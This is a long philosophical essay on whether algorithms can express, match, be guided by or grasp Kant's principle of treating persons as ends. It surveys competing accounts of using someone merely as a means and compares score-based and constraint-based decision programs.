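# Can Algorithms Represent the Kantian Principle of Treating Persons as Ends in Themselves?

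## Kant's principle and what representing it could mean

The principle of treating persons as ends in themselves is a moral requirement that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) published in 1785. It forbids treating a person merely as an instrument and requires some positive regard for the person's own aims. Philosophers call it the humanity formula because Kant worded it as a rule about "humanity". He offered it as one of several versions of a single supreme principle, the categorical imperative. A categorical imperative binds people whatever their goals are, while a hypothetical one, such as "Save now, if your goal is a comfortable old age", applies only to people who have that goal.

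Most philosophers who like Kant's ethics like it because of this formula, according to Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*. It has also attracted people who want computers to behave decently. Whether an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure a computer can carry out) can represent the principle depends on what the principle requires and on what "represent" means, which is not obvious.

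### The humanity formula

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant tells readers to "use humanity, as much in your own person" as in anybody else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Scholars cite the sentence as 4:429, its volume and page in the standard German edition.

Humanity here means the capacity for rational choice, not the human species. It is the capacity to set ends, find means to them and fit them together into a life. Kant applies the principle to "every rational being", so it would protect an angel, an extraterrestrial or a machine that had this capacity. He calls rational beings persons and distinguishes them from things, which lack reason and whose worth depends on what they are good for.

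The phrase "end in itself" is harder. An end is usually a result that somebody sets out to produce, such as losing weight. Humanity already exists, and it is an end because it limits what people may do in pursuit of their other goals. Johnson and Cureton borrow an example from the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard, that people rarely do anything to produce their own self-preservation, but it keeps them from picking fights with mobsters. Humanity is also a positive end, since people can develop it in themselves and help others with the projects they have chosen. *The Formula of Humanity* (McCarty, 2014) explains its special worth, which Kant calls dignity, with a chain in which each thing is useful for the next and gets its value from what comes after it. Humanity stands at the end of all such chains, so giving it up for anything earlier is a bad trade as well as a wrong. Kant's end is therefore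 not a quantity to maximise, which is how a programmer may be used to writing down a goal.

Kant's formula forbids using people *merely* as a means. Taxi passengers use the driver as a means of getting across town, which is normally fine, but they must also treat the driver's humanity as an end. On Johnson and Cureton's account, passengers do this if they behave in a way that the driver could rationally consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. A passenger who leaves without paying uses the driver for the same purpose, but does wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and possible consent is only one of their answers.

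Kant primarily judges maxims, the principles on which people act. A maxim has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". Two people can therefore make the same outward movements on different maxims, and one may act wrongly while the other does not. Kant's other famous formula, the universal law formula, also concerns maxims: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law.

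Kant thought that his formulas all stated the same law. Johnson and Cureton suggest that the most straightforward reading of this claim is that each formula yields exactly the same duties, though some scholars doubt even this. Scholars also dispute which formula Kant preferred to use. In a note to Kant's text, the translator Allen Wood observes that when Kant later worked out a full list of ethical duties, he based only the duty of beneficence on the formula of universal law and drew the other fifteen from the formula of humanity. McCarty doubts that humanity was Kant's working formula, because Kant recommends universal law as the stricter method in the *Groundwork*. The dispute matters to anyone writing software, since successfully formalising one formula may not formalise the other.

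### The four examples

Kant applies both formulas to the same four cases, and builders of formal models have since used those cases as tests. Two concern perfect duties, which require or forbid specific acts and, in Kant's words, permit "no exception to the advantage of inclination". The other two concern imperfect duties, which require a person to adopt an end but leave latitude about how and how far to pursue it.

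In the first case, a man driven to despair by misfortune considers suicide. Kant objects that the man would be using a person, himself, merely as a means of keeping his condition bearable until he dies. Kant postpones questions about amputating a limb or risking death to save one's life.

The second man needs a loan. He knows that he can get one only by promising to repay it, and that he will never be able to. Kant argues that the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment or share the borrower's end. McCarty reports that scholars usually explain this by saying that the deception works only if the lender comes to believe something false, so the borrower uses the lender's power of belief merely as a means. Kant thinks attacks on other people's freedom and property show the same fault even more plainly.

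The third man has a useful talent, but he lives comfortably and prefers amusement to developing it. Kant allows that this may be compatible with preserving humanity, but faults him for doing nothing to further it. McCarty describes such neglect too as using one's own humanity merely as a means, though Kant does not put it that way.

The man in Kant's last example is prosperous, sees others in hardship and decides that it is no concern of his. He will take nothing from them and give them nothing. Kant concedes that humanity could survive if everyone lived this way, but he calls this only a negative agreement with humanity. If another person is an end in itself, that person's ends must "as far as possible" become mine too. Kant leaves open in the *Groundwork* how far that goes. McCarty notes that it cannot mean working full time for the happiness of others, since that would turn the helper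 into a mere means.

A program that checks only whether an action uses somebody will catch the false promise and probably miss the last two cases. The suicide case is also awkward because the person acting is the person used, and a reader can accept the formula while doubting Kant's verdict. It is therefore unclear whether a model that reaches a different verdict has failed.

A programmer looking for something simpler cannot substitute the Golden Rule for the formula either. Kant dismisses "do not do to others what you do not want done to yourself" in a footnote. He objects that it contains no duties to oneself and no duty to help others, since many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. A convicted criminal could also use it to argue against the judge who punishes him.

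### Four senses of "represent"

The claim that a program represents the humanity formula could mean at least four different things, and a story about chess helps to separate them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." Opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, so the remark was useful, but the program contained no line to that effect. Cummins (1986) discusses the story in *Inexplicit Information* and asks what could make such a remark true.

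The first sense of representation is expression. A rule is expressed once someone has stated it in a formal language, for instance as IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN, with some definition of "early". A rule can be expressed without any player to follow it.

A program can also match a rule's verdicts, making the moves the rule implies, without containing the rule. Dennett's chess program did this with the rule of bringing the queen out early. In the explanation Cummins imagines, the program considers its low-value pieces first and turns to more valuable ones only if it finds no good move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves because the programmer was thinking of the later stages of the game. Such moves are scarce early on, so the program finds no high-scoring move among the lesser pieces and reaches the queen far too soon.

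To guide behaviour, a rule has to help cause it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrated this with Danish schoolboys who learn English at two schools. The schools teach different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Kant's formulas could be related in the same way. If they do yield the same duties, a machine could apply the formula of universal law and reach every verdict of the humanity formula without ever using the idea of a person as an end. Being guided by a rule does not guarantee the right verdicts either, since a program guided by the queen rule will still break it if it misjudges how far the game has gone.

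For Quine, a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. This use of "guides" combines knowing a rule with executing it, which Cummins treats separately. He says that executing a rule is not the same as believing it, and that knowing a rule does not guarantee being able to execute it. A chess program may execute an instruction to bring out the queen without being able to reason about that instruction. It has the rule only in the sense that a rubber band has the rule "if pulled, then stretch".

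That leaves grasp, which is understanding a principle and accepting it as a reason. Cummins holds that a system has a belief only if it contains a representation, can use it as a premise in reasoning, and can treat evidence as counting for or against it. A player who grasped the queen rule could explain the purpose of moving the queen early and would begin to doubt the rule after a few games spent rescuing the queen, while the program would keep playing as before. Grasping a moral principle takes more than meeting Cummins's conditions, because a person can believe that a principle is correct without accepting it as a reason to act.

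James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives the closest existing classification. An "implicit" ethical agent, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount, has good conduct built into its design. An "explicit" agent works out what to do from general principles, and a "full" agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommends aiming for the explicit kind. To the worry that a machine without consciousness cannot really do ethics, he replies that a chess computer plays good chess without it. This is a fair reply if the question is whether a machine can reach the right verdicts, but a much weaker one if the question is whether it can grasp the principle. A chess move is equally good whoever makes it and for whatever reason, whereas Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right.

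### What a denial would have to show

"An algorithm cannot represent the principle" can therefore mean several different things. A critic who means that an algorithm cannot express the principle must show that some concept in the formula, most likely "merely" or "end in itself", resists every formal definition, not just that one proposed definition fails.

Anyone who denies that a program could reach the right verdicts needs correct verdicts to compare with the program's, and a reason to think that no procedure could reach them. Kant offers some support for this denial in a passage from his lectures that Johnson and Cureton quote, where he says that moral laws "cannot, after all, have regard to every little circumstance", and that judgment has to settle how they apply. It doesn't follow that a program must fail on the easy cases, or on the four examples in the *Groundwork*.

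The dispute about guidance is over whether the principle causes the conduct, and Kant doubted that we could establish this even for human beings. Someone who keeps a promise may do so from a secret fear of disgrace, and experience can never prove that such a motive was absent. A simple program is easier to examine, because an engineer can delete the instruction that encodes the principle, run the program again and see whether its behavior changes.

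Deciding whether an algorithm can grasp the principle requires a philosophical argument about what it takes to understand a reason and act on it. Many of the best-known objections to moral machines are arguments of this kind, and they may well be right. But even a proof that no computer has free will would not settle whether a logician can state the humanity formula in formal logic.

Johnson and Cureton also emphasize an agent's grasp of moral requirements in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The version revised on October 2, 2025 ends with a section on the ethics of artificial intelligence, which the Winter 2023 version lacked. In it, they ask whether people should try to create artificial agents that match human beings in independent thought and action, and what rights and responsibilities such agents would have. They answer that, from a Kantian standpoint, these questions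 are philosophically interesting but not pressing in practice, because nobody is close to building an artificial moral person. Such a person would have to recognise the authority of unconditional requirements, impose them on itself through its own reason, and necessarily regard itself as free to go beyond its instructions and models.

This demand has roots in Kant's argument for the humanity formula at 4:429. Kant starts from the claim that each rational being necessarily thinks of its own existence as an end in itself, and adds that every other rational being does so on the same ground. The step from there to an objective law is obscure, as McCarty complains. Still, the argument explains why the two encyclopedia authors look to a machine's conception of itself, if it has one, and why good behaviour would not satisfy them, since a system might only be imitating what moral persons do.

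Johnson and Cureton's practical worry is that people who try to make AI "ethical" will come to think they can hand their own responsibilities over to it. They would keep attention on the designers, funders, regulators and users, to whom the duties belong. The warning applies most directly to someone who sees a program produce the right verdicts and concludes that it can bear the blame for wrong ones.

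Johnson and Cureton say very little about building Kantian principles into machines directly. They mention it as one option, alongside designing and using AI well, and cite attempts that go back to the 1970s, including Moshe Kroy's partial formalisation of the categorical imperative in 1976. Anyone attempting it should take seriously their view that the categorical imperative rarely applies to actions directly. On their reading, it supports more specific principles about matters such as lying, coercion and beneficence, and the system of those principles is unfinished. A programmer who applies the categorical imperative directly to cases is therefore using it to do what Kant meant the whole system to do. Johnson and Cureton also discuss a self-driving car that will kill several people unless it steers into a single bystander. They admit that the right choice is not obvious from a Kantian standpoint,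 even for a human driver. Until Kantians agree on the right choice in such a case, no one can judge whether a program's verdict is correct.

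## When a person is used merely as a means

Before a program can apply the ban on using people merely as means, someone has to define "merely as means", and philosophers have offered several incompatible definitions. Most start from Kant's remark that the lender in the false promise example "cannot possibly agree" to how he is treated and so cannot "contain the end of this action". Kant never explains in what sense the lender cannot agree.

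Five cases show how the definitions differ. A borrower gets a loan by making a promise he intends to break. A taxi passenger pays the agreed fare. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. A bystander pushes a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In the last case, from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, a gangster buys coffee from a barista whom he regards as a mere tool. He would treat her in whatever way served him best, which today is to pay her.

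### Using a person at all

Treating a person merely as a means involves using that person, so "use" needs a definition too. Benefiting from somebody is not enough to count as using them. Samuel Kerstein points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* (2023) that a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing does not use the singer. Doing something to a person in pursuit of a goal may not be enough either. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony railing arguably does not use the spectator, who is just in the way.

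On Kerstein's definition, an agent uses another person if and only if she intentionally does something to or with that person to achieve her end, and intends the person's presence or participation to contribute to that end. The bystander on the footbridge uses the heavy man because the plan depends on his body. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing but not intending the deaths of people nearby, does not use those people. The definition also implies that the surgeon uses her patient, which Parfit finds implausible but others accept.

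In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, Kleingeld (2020) looks at the agent's reasoning instead. You use another person if and only if, in the reasoning behind your action, that person serves to realise or promote your ends. If a woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on a man in a drunken coma, thinking he is a large bag, she is not using him in the sense that matters to Kant. Kleingeld adds that someone who gives CPR to a collapsed jogger, purely to help her, does not use her either, since the rescuer's end is to save her life and the means is the CPR. The same would be true of the surgeon.

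In *Never Merely as a Means*, Fahmy (2022) objects that the rescuer plainly needs the jogger to be there. She also thinks Kleingeld's definition misses a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car without thinking about its owner, although Kant gave attacks on property as examples of using people. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld (2024) answers that Kant ties property so closely to its owner that taking the bag is a way of using the owner, much as taking his kidney would be. This may be good Kant scholarship, but it adds a theory of property to what looked like a definition about the agent's thoughts.

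### Actual consent and possible consent

On the simplest account, you use somebody merely as a means if you use them without their actual consent. The taxi driver and the barista have agreed to a sale, but the heavy man hasn't agreed to anything. The lender agreed to a loan, but only because the borrower hid his plan not to repay it. This account must therefore exclude consent that comes from deceit or manipulation, which Kleingeld thinks is possible, at least in principle.

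The unconscious patient is a harder case, because she has not consented either. One reply, which Kerstein's survey credits to Paul Formosa, makes an exception for people who are not competent to consent. The surgeon then does not count as using her merely as a means, but other cases remain difficult. Someone who stands so that a stranger blocks the light from her eyes is using him without asking, yet it is hard to believe that she wrongs him.

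In *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, Onora O'Neill (2004), an influential interpreter of Kant, defines using people as mere means as involving them in a scheme "to which they could not in principle consent". A bank customer uses the teller to get cash, and the teller uses the customer to earn a living, but each can agree to the arrangement. The victim of a false promise cannot, because he doesn't know what the arrangement is. In her 1985 article "Between Consenting Adults", which Fahmy quotes, O'Neill adds that people can consent only where they can also genuinely dissent, which requires being able to "avert or modify the action by withholding consent and collaboration". A mugger's victim lacks this ability because refusing will not stop the robbery.

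On this account, the gangster's case depends on what he would do if the barista refused, which the story leaves out. She has the power to refuse if he would go elsewhere, but she lacks it if he would take the coffee by force, though she may never find out.

Taken literally, the condition also counts against the surgeon, since an unconscious patient cannot avert the operation. O'Neill's defenders can reply by stressing the words "in principle". Life-saving surgery does not depend on the patient being unable to object, and she could have agreed to it the day before.

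Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, gives a test that makes this reply more precise. If your act could no longer be the act you planned once the other person knew your plan and could block it, they cannot assent to it, and you are treating them as a mere means. On Korsgaard's view, a lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway is making a gift or pretending to accept the promise, not accepting it. The surgeon passes the test because surgery is still surgery when the patient knows all about it. For Korsgaard, coercion and deception are the most basic ways of wronging others, because both depend on the victim's powerlessness or ignorance.

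The footbridge case is harder for Korsgaard's possible-consent test. Kleingeld objects that a radical altruist could agree to let a surgeon kill him and use his organs to save five patients, and the surgeon's action would be the same. Since the nature of the action does not rule out consent, the test fails to condemn it even when the victim refuses. The same reasoning applies to pushing the heavy man. Korsgaard's best reply is to describe the action as pushing him *against his will*, which nobody can consent to, just as, in her words, "You cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you". But if the description may include the victim's unwillingness, any use of an unwilling person fails the test, and possible consent differs little from actual consent. A programmer would have to supply the description that a human reader picks without noticing.

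Kleingeld objects to O'Neill for a different reason. She reads O'Neill as asking whether everyone affected could agree to the agent's maxim. A drowning man cannot agree to a passer-by's maxim of never helping anyone, but a passer-by who walks on is not using him. A simple fix is to apply the test only to people the agent uses.

Under another amendment, an agent uses someone merely as a means only if the agent has *made* that person unable to consent. Anyone who rescues the jogger passes this test, but so does a man who sexually assaults somebody whom a stranger has drugged. A husband who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise still fails it, though Kerstein notes that some philosophers accept this result.

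Kant's "cannot possibly agree" can also be read differently. Parfit (2002) notes in *What We Could Rationally Will* that O'Neill and Korsgaard both take the phrase to be about whether people get a chance to consent. Parfit went on to develop a reading that asks whether they could *rationally* consent, meaning whether they would have sufficient reasons to agree if they knew the facts and the choice was theirs. The patient would, and so would the taxi driver. The heavy man might too, since saving five lives may be reason enough to agree, even if his own survival is also reason enough to refuse. The bystander could then push him despite his protests without using him merely as a means, and a surgeon might likewise take the organs of a healthy man who is begging for his life.

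A defender can say that avoiding mere use does not make an act right, so killing the man may be wrong for some other reason. That is fair, but a condition that doesn't rule out what the bystander does has lost much of what attracted people to Kant's formula. Kleingeld adds that the reading has little support in Kant's text. A lender who cannot possibly consent also doesn't actually consent, so the passage fits an actual-consent reading equally well.

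### Sharing the end

Kant's phrase about containing the end suggests another test. An agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot share the agent's end in using them. Here too, the difficulty lies in interpreting "cannot".

Thomas Hill takes the impossibility of sharing an end to be logical. Nobody can make a loan while aiming never to get the money back, since that would be a gift. But this version fails to rule out some muggings. The victim may have been planning to give the mugger a hundred dollars and not have recognised him, so it is logically possible for her to share his end. Korsgaard holds that people cannot share an end if the agent's behaviour prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to it. Kerstein replies with a case in which lost young hikers, too embarrassed to ask for help, secretly follow an experienced walker down a mountain. They prevent him from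 choosing, but it seems harsh to say that they wrong him. Lina Papadaki answers that preventing the choice matters only if the walker had a right to make it. This avoids condemning the hikers, but it requires a theory of rights.

Kerstein's survey also develops a version that rests on practical rationality. Kant held that anyone who wills an end must also will the necessary means within their power, or give the end up. A person cannot share your end if they could not rationally pursue it alongside an end of their own, and would be unwilling to give up their own end even if they knew what your success would bring about. You use them merely as a means if they cannot in this sense share your *proximate* end, the one you aim to bring about directly by using them. The borrower's ultimate end may be to cure cancer, which the lender may well share, but the test applies to the proximate end of getting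 the money without repaying it. A lender who needs the money for his rent cannot rationally will that end as well.

This version handles the five cases better than most others. The patient presumably wants to live, and the barista can share the aim of getting the gangster his coffee. A heavy man who wants to see his daughter's wedding cannot share the bystander's end, unless he would give up the wedding and the rest of his life to save five strangers. The verdict depends on the victim's priorities, which the bystander is unlikely to know.

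Competition is a problem for the test. In a tennis match, each player uses the other in order to win, and neither can rationally will that both win, so the test implies that two fair players use each other merely as means. The players agreed to the match, though, which suggests that a person is used merely as a means only if they can neither consent to the use nor share its end. This revised test would clear the tennis players. It would also clear the husband planning the party, since his sister-in-law can share the aim of keeping his wife unsuspecting. But it would not cover exploitation. In one of Kerstein's examples, a rich man offers to educate a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave. She can prevent this by refusing, but many people would say that he uses her merely as a means.

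### The agent's principles and attitude

Other accounts focus on the person who uses another. On Kleingeld's account, the most exact of these, you use another person merely as a means if and only if you use them to serve your ends without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine actual consent to serving your end in that particular way. In support, Kleingeld cites lectures from the period when Kant was writing the *Groundwork*, in which Kant said that a servant must be an end as well as a means, and explained that the servant "must also will it."

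Her main argument for looking at the agent is a story about a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous experiments. One prisoner, a committed utilitarian, genuinely consents because the results will benefit humanity. The dictator laughs at this and would have used him anyway. It would be odd to conclude that the dictator uses everyone except him merely as a means. Even if the dictator chose only volunteers because she found that funny, she would still be treating their consent as something she happens to prefer, when it ought to limit what she may do.

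Whether an agent uses someone merely as a means also depends on the agent's beliefs. Kleingeld imagines a careful researcher who believes that a subject has consented, when the subject's identical twin has impersonated her. This researcher does not use the subject merely as a means. Another researcher, who proceeds without caring whether anyone has consented, does use her subjects merely as means, even if they have agreed without her knowledge. Culpable mistakes do not excuse the agent, so a man who ignores a woman's visible discomfort and concludes that she consents to sex is still using her merely as a means.

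The ordinary taxi passenger passes this test if he would, on principle, accept the driver's refusal. The bystander on the footbridge fails it. Kleingeld argues that even if the surgeon does count as using the unconscious patient, rescuers may presume that people want to live unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a living will. Kerstein challenges this with the case of a physician who enrols a patient in a study of an experimental treatment that the patient needs to survive. Kleingeld replies that the physician may presume consent to the treatment but not to the study. Researchers would normally ask for consent as soon as the patient could answer, and discard the data if the patient refused.

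Fahmy thinks Kleingeld's account still condemns too much. For example, someone who looks out of the window to see whether passers-by are wearing coats uses them to decide how to dress without asking first. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent must always be explicit, so she may be able to answer this objection. Fahmy also thinks the account condemns too little, because some duties still hold when the other person agrees. She argues that if it would be wrong for people to kill themselves for a certain end, it is wrong for others to kill them for that end, even with their permission.

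Fahmy proposes instead that X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and in doing so violates a duty that X owes to Y, whether or not Y could have waived it. This agrees with ordinary judgement in many cases, but only because whoever applies it already knows what people owe one another. Fahmy accepts this, and thinks the duties have to come from the other half of the formula, which requires treating people as ends.

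Parfit's account depends on the user's attitude. On his rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use them and also regard them as a mere tool, "someone whose well-being and moral claims we ignore", whom we would treat in whatever way best achieved our aims. The gangster fits this definition, but Kant's own example of the false promise may not. A borrower who would never have made his false promise if it could bankrupt the lender has some regard for the lender, and so does not treat him *merely* as a means. Parfit's best defence is that "merely" ordinarily means this, and that a lie can be wrong without treating anyone merely as a means.

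### Verdicts on the five cases

The table shows whether the agent uses the other person merely as a means if each condition is treated as a complete test. Several philosophers offer their conditions only as sufficient, so "no" in those rows means that the condition is not met, though the agent may still be using the person merely as a means.

| The agent uses the person and… | False promise | Paid taxi ride | Unconscious patient | Footbridge | Gangster |
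|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the person has not consented | Yes | No | Yes, without a special exception | Yes | No |
| the person could not stop it by refusing | Yes | No | Yes, if read literally | Yes | Only if he would override a refusal |
| the nature of the action rules out consent | Yes | No | No | Depends on the description | No |
| the person could not rationally consent | Usually | No | No | Perhaps not | No |
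| the person could not share the end | Usually | No | No | Usually | No |
| the agent does not, on principle, make the use conditional on consent | Yes | No, if the passenger would accept a refusal on principle | No | Yes | Yes |
| the agent regards the person as a mere tool | Only if the borrower is ruthless | No, unless the passenger thinks like the gangster | No | Depends on the bystander | Yes |
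| the agent violates a duty owed to the person | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, unless his contempt violates a duty |

The accounts nearly agree about the false promise, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of their conditions began as interpretations of that example. Fahmy suspects that scholars have read too much into it. In lending, the owner's consent changes what others may do, and a condition drawn from lending may not suit a rescue. The accounts disagree about the footbridge case, which is a fairer test.

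### Whether it is always wrong

Kant thought that using someone merely as a means is always wrong. Parfit offers a counterexample: a gangster who treats a barista merely as a means but seems to do nothing wrong in buying a coffee. The blog post *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) traces how Parfit revised the principle in response to such cases. He first widened it to cover people who come close to treating someone merely as a means, because otherwise a tiny amount of concern would be enough to escape it. He then considered an egoist who saves a life only for the reward. The egoist deserves no praise, but saving the life is not wrong, so Parfit's next version condemns treating someone merely as a means, or coming close to it, only if the act is also likely to harm that person.

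Harm may be the wrong condition to add. In another of Kerstein's examples, a salesman threatens to reveal that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads anyway. She takes the threat for a bad joke and willingly hands them over. He has not harmed her, and she has consented, yet some philosophers believe he has wronged her. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, would say that he has only shown a bad attitude. Adding lack of consent instead does not settle the matter, because the rich man who buys a slave has her consent.

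Kleingeld defends Kant by judging the outward act separately from the maxim behind it. Her example is a would-be hero who roams the parks looking for unconscious joggers to resuscitate, purely to become famous. Like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the regular price out of self-interest, the hero does what duty requires on a bad maxim. He may give CPR, but he wrongs the jogger by using him merely as a means to fame. The gangster's purchase should be judged the same way. Kleingeld later added that an outward act is itself forbidden if nobody could perform it without using someone merely as a means, as with taking organs from an unsuspecting healthy person. Her account is the most convincing way to keep Kant's rule that we must never use a person merely as a means.

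Kleingeld's defence requires separate verdicts on the act and the maxim. A program that only labels acts as permitted or forbidden cannot record what is wrong with the gangster's maxim.

Kerstein would weaken the "never" in the rule against using people merely as means. Suppose two muggers attack a man, who shoves one into the other and escapes. He uses the mugger he shoves, and that mugger had no chance to refuse. An exception for people defending themselves or others against being used this way would cover this case, but it would make the definition clumsier. It would not cover using one unwilling person to save a million from a nuclear attack. Some philosophers conclude that there is always a strong reason against using people merely as means, but that other reasons can outweigh it. A programmer who follows them needs a way to weigh those reasons, and none of the definitions provides one.

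### What a machine would have to know

To apply the actual-consent account, a machine would need information about what the person agreed to, whether they understood it, and whether anyone deceived or pressured them. A signed form is evidence of some of this. Formal definitions of deception and consent could make the conditions more exact, but somebody would still have to find out whether the conditions were met.

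The possible-consent accounts require a machine to reason about what did not happen. To apply O'Neill's condition, it must predict whether a refusal would have stopped the action. Korsgaard's test also requires a settled way of describing actions, since the footbridge verdict changes with the description. To judge rational consent, the machine would have to weigh the heavy man's reasons to live against his reasons to save five others. To judge whether he could share the bystander's end, it would have to know what he would be willing to give up. A formal reading of "means" might establish that his body stops the trolley, but these other judgments are harder.

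Kleingeld's and Parfit's accounts depend on facts about the agent that his behavior may not reveal. The gangster pays for his coffee as any other customer would. To apply either account, a machine would need information about what he intends and what he would have done if the barista had refused.

If the machine is the agent, its engineers can investigate this more directly by running the same program again with a person who refuses and seeing whether it stops. That would be good evidence about O'Neill's condition, but it would not show that the program meets Kleingeld's, which requires the agent to make consent a matter of principle. Kleingeld's dictator who, for her own amusement, picks only volunteers would also stop at a refusal. A program might likewise stop only because its designers penalised complaints, and the test would not reveal the difference.

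Kerstein ends his survey by suggesting that there may be no single concept of using someone merely as a means, only a set of overlapping ones. If so, programmers have no agreed specification to encode, and anyone who writes one must choose among these concepts. When their program classifies the surgeon's act as wrong, the code may contain an error, or it may correctly implement O'Neill's condition.

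## What treating a person as an end requires

Someone can violate Kant's formula without using anybody, like the prosperous man in Kant's example who ignores other people's hardship. Interpreters disagree about what treating humanity as an end involves, especially about whether the right response to a person's worth is respect or producing more of what has that worth.

Kant contrasts dignity with price. A thing has a price if something else could replace it as an equivalent. The owner of a wrecked taxi, for example, can buy another and be no worse off. Even things that nobody sells can have this kind of worth. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, mentions an example from Kant's lectures, the moon, which has worth as a means because it lights up the earth. A person has dignity, which means that nothing, not even another person, could make up for their loss.

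### Respecting and promoting

Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting something means letting it limit what you do. Someone who wanted to promote promise-keeping would break his own promise if that led five other people to keep theirs, but someone who respected promises would keep his own even then.

Bader argues that dignity calls only for respect. On his reading of Kant, people can promote only states of affairs, such as someone being happy, because only these can result from action, whereas a person already exists when the action begins. He therefore calls dignity a status and thinks the common phrase "the value of humanity" is misleading.

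For programmers, the most important part of Bader's case concerns trade-offs. Values can be compared, so anyone who treats dignity as a value has to explain why nobody may trade it. Treating dignity as infinite, or as incomparable with the worth of things, would rule out giving up a person for any number of taxis. It would not rule out giving up one person for two, because one person's dignity still seems comparable with another's. Bader quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that on such a view Kant should have told people to "minimize the use of humanity simply as a means".

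Another American philosopher, David Cummiskey, thinks that Kantians should accept something close to this. He calls his position Kantian consequentialism. He argues that if rational beings have unconditional worth, everyone has a reason to protect as many of them as possible and to help them flourish, and that Kant's arguments do not support a further rule against sacrificing one to save more. Somebody who kills one person to save five may give all six the same weight, without thinking that the one has a price, and can object that refusing to act gives the five too little. Cummiskey ranks the existence and development of rational beings above happiness, so he does not let pleasure outweigh lives.

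Cummiskey is right that "persons are ends" does not by itself entail a ban on sacrificing them. But his conclusion depends on the premise that five people contain more of something valuable than one person does, which many Kantians reject. If each person is irreplaceable, saving five does not compensate the one who dies. A Kantian who says this still has to explain why numbers seem to matter when a lifeboat can reach either five swimmers or one.

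Bader also argues that the same thing cannot call for both respect and promotion, because we respect existing things and promote states of affairs, which belong to different categories. This weakens the positive half of the formula less than it seems to, since a doctor can respect her patient and also promote the patient's recovery.

### Helping people with their ends

Helping people means furthering projects that they "have willingly adopted for themselves" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An uncle who pays for his niece's piano lessons when she wants to be a welder is furthering his own idea of her good.

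Kant's duty to help others leaves people some choice about whom to help and when, which a rule of helping as many people as possible would remove. Suppose a retired nurse has a free Saturday. She can drive a friend to a hospital appointment, pack food parcels for forty strangers or go fishing. If she had to help as many people as possible, she would have to pack parcels, and probably do the same every Saturday. Kant's duty lets her drive the friend, and on some Saturdays it lets her fish. She violates the duty if she adopts a policy of ignoring other people's needs. Bader argues that accounts that base the duty on a value would also remove this choice, because they would forbid people to pursue their own happiness whenever they could be helping someone. He adds that these accounts cannot easily explain why the duty concerns people in need and not everyone who would enjoy a favour.

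A duty with latitude is therefore different from a duty to help as many people as possible, which is roughly the duty imposed by the "meritorious principle" in Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen's formal model of the humanity formula. A quota would not capture latitude either, because someone required to help ten people a year could do so without caring about any of them, and could then ignore anyone else who needed help.

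A program therefore cannot usually find a breach of this duty by checking one action at a time. It would need a record of what the agent does over months or years, and some evidence of why. Easy rescues may be an exception, since a man who will not throw a rope to someone drowning in front of him leaves little doubt about his policy. It is also unclear whether a machine should have any latitude. People need it partly because they have lives of their own to lead. A delivery robot has no such life, so its designers would need some other reason for letting it pass a person it could help.

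### One score and three alternatives

Many decision programs add up gains and losses and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose a traffic program counts a death as −1,000,000 points and a minute saved as +1. Killing a pedestrian to save 900,000 drivers a minute each scores −100,000, so the program rejects it. With 1,100,000 drivers, the score is +100,000, and the program kills the pedestrian. A larger penalty only increases the number of drivers needed. If a death counts as −*L* points and each beneficiary gains *b* points, benefits to more than *L*/*b* people outweigh the death.

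An infinite penalty would remove this threshold but make the program useless. Any chance of a death, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so a one-in-a-billion risk would score the same as certain killing.

A program with a hard constraint first discards every option that breaks a rule, then picks the best-scoring option from the rest. This suits Kant's idea of an end that limits the pursuit of other ends, because the program won't reconsider a discarded option, however many minutes it would save. But if a car's brakes fail and every path leads to a death, the rule "never kill" discards every option. The programmer must then supply a fallback, and the moral choice depends on it. The rule "never use anyone merely as a means" discards nothing in this case, because the car uses nobody whichever way it turns, so the choice depends on the score.

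Hard constraints also work badly when actions carry risk. A car that had to avoid every chance of killing someone could never drive, so the rule needs a threshold. Suppose it forbids any manoeuvre with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody. A manoeuvre with a 1 in 12,000 chance is then permitted. Two of them carry a combined risk of about 1 in 6,000, which is forbidden if the programmer counts them as one manoeuvre and permitted if she counts them separately. A million such manoeuvres, each permitted, would kill about 83 people on average.

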